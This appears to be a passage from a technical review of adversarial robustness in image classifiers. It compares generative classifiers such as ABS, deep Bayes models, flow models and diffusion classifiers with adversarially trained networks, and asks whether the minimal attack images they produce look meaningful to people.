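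A common assumption is that realistic images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel patterns. Slightly lengthening the beak in a photograph of a bird moves the image along this surface, while adding a faint speckle that no camera would produce moves it off the surface. The proposal, which builds on this assumption, is that a classifier has meaningful gradients when changes off the surface affect it less than changes along it.

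For very small changes, the two properties are the same thing. If u is a small random change, a classifier's score f changes by about ∇f · u, where ∇f is the gradient. If u has the same spread in every direction, the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Taking only the part of u that leads off the manifold gives

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] = ‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

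The left side is the share of the classifier's sensitivity that comes from changes leading away from realistic images. The right side is the share of the squared gradient that points away from them. If one is close to zero, so is the other, and an attack that follows the gradient will change the image into another fairly realistic one. For larger changes, the argument holds only if the surface also does not curve too sharply.

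Robust training does not mention realistic images, so it is not obvious why it should favour one kind of direction. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a training method that penalises large gradients. The penalty splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇_on f‖² + λ‖∇_off f‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier has to keep some sensitivity along the surface, or it could not tell the classes apart. It can reduce its sensitivity to changes that lead off the surface without making any more errors on real images. Training therefore removes that part first. If the penalty keeps growing, it eventually reduces the useful sensitivity too, and accuracy should fall.

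Their experimental results match this prediction. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at many strengths, and used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lie along the surface. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond some point, accuracy and both kinds of sensitivity fell.

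The gradients looked most meaningful at intermediate strengths. Similarly, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from a network trained at a budget of 3 changed people's answers more efficiently than those from networks trained at 1 or 10. Networks trained at excessive strength also resemble the networks of Tramèr and colleagues that kept their answer when people saw a different digit, because they no longer respond to some changes between realistic images.

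Srinivas and colleagues scored each gradient by its LPIPS similarity to the corresponding gradient of a diffusion model, which is itself generative, rather than asking people to judge it. Robust networks with high scores therefore resemble generative models in this respect. Whether they also resemble people depends on how well the diffusion model and LPIPS stand in for human judgement. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model is only an approximation, and that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to the pattern they observed.

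The link between robustness and meaningful gradients also seems to work in the other direction. Roy Ganz and colleagues (2023) trained networks to have meaningful gradients and found that this made them more robust. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) makes practical use of the link by adversarially training a classifier so that its gradients can steer an image generator.

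### Testing the explanation on a generative model that fails

If sensitivity to unrealistic changes is the common cause, it should also explain why some generative classifiers are easy to fool. The earlier four-pixel example, in which an unrealistically fragile classifier assumed very little noise in the last pixel, can test this. Real images hardly vary in that pixel, so a change to it counts as leading away from realistic images. With equal noise in every pixel, only about 0.005% of the gradient's squared length points in that unrealistic direction, compared with 99.98% under the narrow noise assumption. The explanation therefore correctly distinguishes the fragile classifier from the one that assumes equal noise.

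It works less well when Srinivas and colleagues extend it to the best possible classifier. They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true distribution of every class, lie along the part of the manifold that carries information about the label. They then propose that people find a classifier's gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients lie there. But if the last pixel really behaves as the fragile classifier models it, that classifier is optimal, and the pixel carries information about the label. The classifier's gradient then satisfies the condition, although people would find nothing meaningful in it. The 10,000 weak features of Tsipras and colleagues raise the same problem.

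The argument is weakest in assuming a sharp surface. Real images vary a lot in some directions and a little in others, and a classifier can use reliable differences that are too small to see. Srinivas and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by adding noise to the images, because otherwise the optimal classifier would be undefined off the surface.

In the four-pixel example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel raises the variance of the last pixel from 0.0001 to 0.2501 and that of the others from 1 to 1.25. The gradient becomes (−0.8, 0, 0.8, 0.04), which again points almost entirely from one class's visible pattern to the other's. The noise hides differences that are small compared with it and leaves the larger ones, which people are more likely to notice.

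Adversarial training may work in a similar way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a simplified classifier that learns a covariance, a table of how widely each feature varies and how features vary together. When two classes share a covariance Σ and have averages m_A and m_B, the gradient from A towards B is

Σ⁻¹ (m_B − m_A)

As the attacker's L2 budget grows, adversarial training moves the learned covariance towards the identity matrix, which gives every feature the same width and treats the features as unrelated. The gradient then moves closer to m_B − m_A, the difference between the two averages. In this model, adversarial training leads to nearly the same assumption that Schott and colleagues built into ABS by using a single σ. The match is only suggestive for real networks, because they do not store a covariance.

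On this account, the effect depends more on whether a classifier treats small changes in every pixel as equally unimportant than on whether it models images. A generative classifier can do this through its noise assumption, and a discriminative one can learn it from attacked or noisy images. The kernel density estimator also uses one width for all pixels, but its labels match people's on digits and it fails on photographs, so a classifier must also have a good model of what distinguishes the classes, or good learned features for telling them apart.

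### Images far from any photograph

Most experiments on robust networks start from real images and change them by limited amounts. Robust discriminative networks seem to behave less like people on images farther from real ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat". They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9.

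They measured how varied the resulting images were with the participation ratio

d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where λ_j is the amount of variation along the j-th independent direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values. For real photographs of one class, d was about 10, while for an ordinary network it was about 3,060, so the network accepts images that vary in almost every possible way. Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values, but even the most robust had values of about 250.

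Most of the images looked like noise. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable objects, one with 60% produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. The recognisable images came from the classes with the lowest values of d for each network. Salvatore and colleagues judged what was recognisable themselves. Their threshold was demanding, since robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to real photographs that they classify correctly, so the images come from a high-confidence region that the network rarely reaches in practice.

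Golan and colleagues' results suggest that generative modelling may help most on images far from the training data. Their images also started from noise, and on digits ABS had a clear advantage over two adversarially trained networks (0.67 against 0.57 and 0.46). ABS can be confident about an image only if it can generate something close to it, whereas adversarial training imposes no such requirement on images far from the training data. The advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, but the joint energy model tested there is only partly generative. Its likelihood comes from an ordinary network's scores, so it may also accept many meaningless images.

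A cleaner experiment would train two versions of the architecture that the joint energy model shares with the wide residual network, one with the generative objective and the other adversarially. Researchers would adjust the adversarial training until fooling either version took equally large changes to an image. They would then show people minimal attack images for both versions, along with images grown from noise. If people relabelled the two sets of attack images equally often but recognised the objects grown from noise only for the generative version, robustness would explain the relabelling, and the generative objective would matter only far from real photographs.

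## Whether the effect survives stronger attacks and natural photographs

Any claim about minimal attack images depends on how good the attack is, because an attack returns only the smallest change it found. A stronger attack might find a smaller change that looks quite different.

The earlier four-pixel example shows how a weak attack can mislead. Its two classifiers share the same class averages, but the second assumes almost no noise in the fourth pixel. Suppose an attacker doesn't know this and blends the class A image with the class B average until the label changes. Both classifiers tie at the halfway image, (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.005), after an L2 change of 0.71. The attacker would conclude that both have meaningful attack images, although an invisible change of 0.015 is enough to fool the second. Asking people to label the images would not expose the mistake, because the attack produces the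 same image for both classifiers.

Latent Descent also works by blending, so the claim about ABS rests on the other attacks that Schott and colleagues ran.

### How hard the attacks on ABS were

The strongest attacks usually follow the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the model's scores. ABS makes this difficult because it scores an image only after searching for the best code for each digit. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this structure prevents attackers from computing gradients and "might give the model an unfair advantage". They also said more effective attacks may exist, and promised to release the trained model so that others could look for them.

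As a substitute, they estimated gradients by changing one pixel at a time and recording how the scores changed. This takes a lot of computation, about 63 million drawings for a single gradient estimate if every classification repeats the full search for codes.

The table gives the median L2 distance that several of their attacks needed against ABS and against the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues.

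| Attack | What the attacker uses | ABS | Network of Madry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Estimated gradients | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Boundary Attack | Only the final labels | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Latent Descent | The model's own drawings | 2.7 | Not applicable |
| Basic Iterative Method | Estimated gradients | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Transfer attacks | Gradients of a different network | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Smallest change from any attack | | 2.3 | 1.4 |

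The Madry network's measured robustness again depended heavily on the choice of attacks. At an L2 budget of 1.5, it kept at least 88% accuracy against every attack that used exact, estimated or transferred gradients, but the Boundary Attack reduced its accuracy to 37%.

For ABS, three quite different attacks stopped at similar distances, between 2.4 and 2.7. If a much smaller change were easy to find, at least one of them would probably have found it, but all three could have missed one that is hard to find.

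ABS may also have a more usable gradient than the experiments suggest. Once the search has found the best code for an image, changing the image very slightly also moves the best code slightly. But that movement has almost no effect on the score, because the score is flat around its maximum. The attacker can therefore treat the codes as fixed. If G₃ and G₅ are the best drawings of a 3 and a 5 for the image, the gradient of the lead of 5 over 3 is approximately

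(G₅ − G₃) / σ²

ABS already produces both drawings when it classifies the image, so finding this direction takes almost no extra computation. No attack in Schott and colleagues' results table uses it directly. Latent Descent comes closest, but it moves towards the drawing of the wrong digit and ignores the drawing of the right one. An attack that followed the difference between the drawings and updated them after each step would be a natural next test. The approximation fails if the search misses the best code or if two very different codes fit equally well.

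### What lies between the guarantee and the attacks

For a typical digit, the smallest change that fools ABS is between the guaranteed radius (0.69 on average) and the distance found by attack (a median of 2.3). Comparing a mean with a median is slightly misleading, but Schott and colleagues also report a median guarantee of 0.06 under L∞, apparently for ABS. The median attack size there is 0.23, about four times as large.

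Whether attack images are meaningful depends heavily on the true minimum. An L2 change of 2.3 equals switching about five pixels from black to white, which could add part of a stroke. A change of 0.8 is less than one pixel's worth. If the true minimum for a typical digit were 0.8, hardly anyone would notice the attack, and ABS would have the same fault as an ordinary network.

The guarantee could also simply be too cautious, because it assumes the worst case, in which the image lies on the line between the two drawings. Suppose instead that an image lies 4 units from the best 3 and 5 units from the best 5, and that the two drawings are 3 units apart. (Real handwriting contains details that neither decoder can draw, so both distances can be large even when the drawings are close.) Ignoring the penalties for unusual codes, the guaranteed radius is (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5. If the drawings stay fixed,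 the image must actually move by

(5² − 4²) / (2 × 3) = 1.5

before the two digits tie. The guarantee is three times too small, so caution alone could produce a gap about as large as the one for ABS. But if the decoder for 5 can also produce other drawings, some of them might reduce the true distance to anything between 0.5 and 1.5.

Closing the gap would require either a stronger attack that still finds nothing much below 2.3 or a tighter calculation that accounts for how the drawings can change.

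### Two generative classifiers with exact gradients

Some generative classifiers allow exact gradients, and attacks on them have been much more successful. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns each combination of image and label an energy, which is lower for more probable combinations. They wanted to know whether generative training protects a model by teaching it what real images look like. They chose this model because most other generative models of the time either had no usable gradients or needed a separate discriminative classifier on top, and an attack might then succeed only against the added classifier.

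The deep Boltzmann machine mislabelled 0.88% of unaltered MNIST digits and 97.5% of digits altered within an L∞ limit of 0.25. The attack was apparently a one-step method that changes every pixel by the full limit in whichever direction raises the loss. A comparable one-step attack on ABS, using estimated gradients, needed a median L∞ change of 0.27 to fool it, so it succeeded on fewer than half of the digits at 0.25.

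This result adds to the evidence that being generative does not make a classifier robust. It also shows that attack images for generative classifiers can be meaningless, if people still read the altered digits correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues believe people can read them correctly, but report no experiment with labellers.

In labels that Tramèr and colleagues collected, people relabelled only 26% of the digits that a researcher had deliberately redrawn within an L∞ budget of 0.3. An attack with a budget of 0.25 is unlikely to change more of people's labels by accident, so most of the deep Boltzmann machine's errors were probably on digits that people would still read correctly.

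The same comparison counts against ABS. Its accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 is 8%, so it makes far more errors than we would expect from the 26% if it changed its answers only where people do. Still, many of the altered digits could have looked ambiguous.

A network's confidence can also matter more than whether it is generative. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple non-generative radial basis function network, which detects each class only near a learned template. The one-step attack fooled it on 55.4% of the digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

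Li and colleagues' deep Bayes classifiers are a better comparison with ABS. They do not search for the best code, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole calculation. Li and colleagues tested four generative versions, which differ in how the label, the code and the image depend on each other.

On MNIST at L∞ 0.3, projected gradient descent left these versions with between 6% and 31% accuracy. Adding momentum to the attack, so that each step partly continues the previous ones, left them with between 2% and 9%. The version that had kept 31% dropped to 5%. This small change to a standard attack made a large difference, even though the gradients had already been available.

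Li and colleagues also checked whether the gradients were misleading, in which case attacks that avoid them should do better. They trained substitute networks to imitate each classifier, attacked the substitutes and tested the resulting images on the original classifier. They also ran an attack that only observes the output scores. On MNIST, these attacks left between 40% and 79% accuracy, so attacks using the exact gradients were clearly the most effective. This doesn't show that the best attack was close to the strongest possible one, since adding momentum had made the attack stronger.

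The 2% to 9% accuracy is close to the 8% for ABS, which suggests that the lack of exact gradients did not make ABS look much more robust under L∞ than it is. There is no such check for L2. The claim about meaningful attack images, which Li and colleagues also make for their own classifiers, is mostly about L2.

### Why photographs make the class harder to determine

Almost all the evidence that attack images are meaningful comes from MNIST, where most of the variation between images is in the digit. Photographs also vary in many ways unrelated to their labels. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS labelled only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly. Because ABS disagrees with people on almost half of the images before any attack, the distance to its decision boundary is weak evidence of how well it agrees with them.

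Li and colleagues had the same difficulty. Two of their generative classifiers scored below 50% on CIFAR-10, so they used only photographs of airplanes and frogs, on which the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. The generative classifiers were again harder to fool than the discriminative ones, and the changes needed to fool them were visible. But Li and colleagues described the images attacked with large L∞ budgets as heavily distorted and "not ambiguous", meaning that they did not look like something between an airplane and a frog.

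Visible changes to a photograph can therefore be meaningless. These attacks used a fixed budget and may have gone well past the decision boundary, so the comparison with digits is not exact. Li and colleagues suspect that per-pixel squared error is a poor way to model natural images. When they modelled the internal features of an ordinary image-recognition network instead of the pixels, their classifiers reached about 90% accuracy on all ten classes and resisted attacks better than that network did. However, using those features meant that part of each classifier had been trained discriminatively.

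Fetaya and colleagues explain why a model that is good at describing photographs may be poor at labelling them. Training a generative model minimises

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first term measures how well the model describes the image, and the second how well it predicts the label. If the model gives each of ten classes the same probability, the second term is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The flow models in the study needed about 3.5 bits for each colour value, which is more than 10,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The label term is then about one part in three thousand of the total, so predicting the label better barely lowers the total that training minimizes.

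Their results fit this. The CIFAR-10 model with the best likelihood, 3.47 bits per value, labelled only 56.8% of photographs correctly. Adding a direct penalty for wrong labels raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood to 3.54 bits per value. Across 3,072 colour values, that difference of 0.07 bits adds up to about 215 bits, many times the information a label can carry.

If the background were equally probable under every class, its contribution would cancel when the classifier compared them. But small differences between classes can add up across an image. Suppose an error in the model makes each colour value more probable under "ship" than under "horse" by 0.01 in log-likelihood. Over 3,072 values, this adds up to about 31. A lead of about 14 over each of the other nine classes is enough for a probability of 99.999%, so the background could determine the label with near certainty.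 An attacker could exploit the same sensitivity by making many tiny changes that each shift the likelihoods slightly in the same direction.

Fetaya and colleagues found another difference when they blended two real images from different classes. On MNIST, their model gave the blends much lower likelihoods than either original digit. On CIFAR-10, it gave the blends higher likelihoods than the real photographs and could classify them confidently. The CIFAR-10 model therefore has no region of improbable images between classes.

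The Boundary Attack was modified to fool the classifier and pass the likelihood threshold at the same time. It starts from a real image of the target class, which passes the threshold, and moves towards the image being attacked. On MNIST, it never succeeded within an L2 budget of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on every image within a budget of 33/255, or about 0.13.

A change of 0.13, spread evenly over a photograph, alters each colour value by about 0.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. This is small enough to conclude, without a labelling study, that people would not relabel the photograph. It is the clearest case of a generative classifier whose minimal attack images are not meaningful. Fetaya and colleagues saw similar problems in a different type of generative model, which predicts an image one pixel at a time.

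### How a diffusion model classifies a photograph

Diffusion models handle photographs much better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, use one as a classifier in much the same way as Jaini and colleagues did, but test it under attack. The classifier first adds random noise ε to the image x:

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε

where t is the noise level, and α_t and σ_t set how much of the image and of the noise the mixture contains. The diffusion model then receives the noisy image and a class label y, and predicts the noise that was added. Its average error for that class is

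D_y = average over t and ε of w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the model's prediction and w_t a weight for each noise level. If the label is right, it should help the model to predict what belongs to the picture and what is noise, so its error should be slightly smaller. The classifier converts the errors into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(−D_y) / Σ_c exp(−D_c)

For example, a class whose error is 2.3 lower than another's is about ten times as probable. This approximates Bayes' rule with all classes equally common, because −D_y is, up to a constant, a lower bound on log p(x|y).

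Chen and colleagues also analyse an ideal diffusion model that fits a set of photographs perfectly. A classifier built from it assigns an image to the class whose stored photographs are closest, and it kept 100% accuracy under attack. But they fitted the model to the test photographs as well as the training ones. An attack within the standard L∞ budget of 8/255 leaves an image very close to its original, which the model already contains, so the result is weak evidence about new photographs. An ideal model fitted only to the training photographs would behave much like the kernel density estimator, which did badly on photographs in the experiment by Golan and colleagues. The usefulness of diffusion classifiers therefore depends on how the real network differs from this ideal.

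Their real diffusion classifier labelled 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so the dominance of the background does not prevent high accuracy. Its robust accuracy was only 35.9% at L∞ 8/255. To improve this, they added a step called likelihood maximisation, which changes each colour value by up to 8/255 before classification to make the image more probable under the diffusion model, without using any label. They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier. The table shows results on 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images.

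| Classifier | Unaltered images | L∞ attacks, 8/255 | L2 attacks, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier with a score-based model | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint energy model | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Network adversarially trained under L∞ | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |

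The first row is another reason not to treat all generative classifiers alike. This classifier uses a score-based model, which is closely related to a diffusion model, and it also compares class likelihoods using Bayes' rule, yet it classified none of the attacked images correctly.

Most of the robustness under L∞ comes from likelihood maximisation. Applying it before an ordinary discriminative network gives 71.7% robust accuracy, and replacing that network with the diffusion classifier adds only four points. Generative classification matters more under L2, where the diffusion classifier reaches 77.0% without likelihood maximisation.

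The 4.8-point lead over the adversarially trained network is also less secure than it looks, because it amounts to about 24 of the 512 images.

### Attacks on diffusion classifiers

Chen and colleagues had already helped to show that defences based on diffusion models had been overestimated. One such defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. By computing exact gradients and averaging over the random noise, they cut DiffPure's accuracy at L∞ 8/255 from a reported 71.3% to 44.5%. They observed that the attack left traces in the cleaned image that caused the classifier to mislabel it, but could not make the diffusion model turn the pictured object into one of another class. This suggests that the attack's changes to the images were not meaningful.

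The Robust Diffusion Classifier is hard to attack for a similar reason to ABS, since it also adjusts something by optimisation before classifying. Exact gradients require differentiating through those adjustments, which takes so much memory that Chen and colleagues could do it only for one adjustment step, not for the five that the classifier normally uses. They ran three attacks designed for it:

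- An approximate attack treats likelihood maximisation as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients. It gave the 75.7% in the table.
- An attack that also searches for images the diffusion model finds probable, so that likelihood maximisation has less reason to alter them, left 77.5%.
- An exact-gradient attack on the one-step version left 69.5%, compared with 69.9% for the approximate attack.

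The close match on the one-step version suggests that the approximate attack is a good substitute for exact gradients, but it does not test the five-step version directly. Chen and colleagues also found that the gradients barely varied between runs, so randomness is not hiding them.

The plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55% both before and after StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing its brightness. The same attack cut the adversarially trained network's score to 3%. The diffusion classifier's unchanged score could mean that it is very robust or that the attack did not work properly on it.

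Stronger tests remain difficult because they require so much computation. In *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, Mei, Dong and Xu (2024) argue that large diffusion models need too much computation to be fully evaluated under strong attacks without difficulty, and propose a smaller model that predicts labels directly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still describes computation as a barrier to full evaluation on ImageNet, because a diffusion classifier has to denoise an image once for each of the 1,000 classes.

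*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it could not follow their gradients properly. The paper therefore uses 200 attack steps with exact gradients and averages over 20 noise samples at each step. The defence it tests cleans an image before an ordinary classifier labels it, so the results do not transfer directly to diffusion classifiers.

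Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small classifiers on only the internal features of a diffusion model and reported up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same classifier kept only 44% under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, so its accuracy under AutoAttack should have been no higher than 44% under the same conditions. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* found that the robustness of these classifiers fell substantially when the attack averaged over the random noise, and that with fixed noise they resisted only small changes. These classifiers are discriminative, but the results show how easily randomness in a diffusion model can be mistaken for robustness.

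### A guarantee for photographs

A guarantee covers every attack within its radius, so it doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks were. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves that a small L2 change can alter the plain diffusion classifier's probabilities only by a limited amount. In the paper's setting, each unit of change can shrink the top class's lead by at most about 2.6. That lead is at most 1, so the guaranteed radius cannot exceed 0.39, and the paper's average was 0.156.

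As with ABS, the attacks found no adversarial images nearly that close. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the diffusion classifier still labelled 77.0% of the attacked images correctly. For most photographs, the true distance to the nearest adversarial image could lie anywhere in between.

To get stronger guarantees, they changed the classifier. The new version adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p_A of the copies get the winning label and at most a share p_B get any other, the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

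R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The classifier estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

Ordinary classifiers often mislabel such noisy copies unless they were trained on them. A diffusion model is already trained on noisy images, so Chen and colleagues derived a way to directly estimate the likelihood of a noisy copy under each class. Their classifier labelled 91.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. It was provably right for 82.2% of them after any L2 change below 0.25, for 70.7% below 0.5 and for 54.5% below 0.75.

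A change with an L2 size of 0.75 shifts each colour value by about 3.5 on the 0 to 255 scale if spread evenly, so for most photographs people's labels would not change either. The guarantee therefore rules out some of the failures that Fetaya and colleagues found in flow models. It does not cover the standard L∞ budget, which allows changes with an L2 size of up to 1.74, and it does not apply to the Robust Diffusion Classifier. It also does not show what an image looks like once the classifier's answer changes.

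### Who has looked at the attack images

The table sets out what the attack images for each generative classifier look like, and how we know.

| Classifier and attack | Appearance of the attack images | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ABS, digits, L2 | Often between two digits | Inspection by Schott and colleagues |
| Deep Bayes, digits, L2 | Mostly ambiguous | Inspection by Li and colleagues |
| Deep Bayes, airplanes and frogs, large L∞ budgets | Distorted but not ambiguous | Inspection by Li and colleagues |
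| Deep Boltzmann machine, digits, L∞ 0.25 | Probably still the original digit | Inferred from human labels for other altered digits |
| Flow models, photographs, L2 0.13 | The same as the original | Inferred from the size of the change |
| Diffusion classifiers, photographs | Unknown | The main experiments report only accuracy |

None of these judgements comes from people outside the research teams who labelled the attack images. The studies by Golan and colleagues and by Jaini and colleagues include human data, but neither covers minimal attack images.

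The human labels that Bartoldson and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of how many of a diffusion classifier's errors people would share. They attacked a discriminative network at the same L∞ budget of 8/255 and estimated that people would mislabel about 10 in every 100 attacked photographs. The plain diffusion classifier mislabelled 64 in every 100. If attacks on it change what people see about as often, people would still recognise the original object in at least 54 of those 64.

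The Robust Diffusion Classifier mislabelled about 24 in every 100 images. By the same reasoning, people could also misread up to 10 of those 24, which leaves at least 14 errors that people would not make. People could misread more than 10 if attacks on a diffusion classifier add more of the new object to a photograph than attacks on a discriminative network do. Only human labels for those particular images could show whether this happens.
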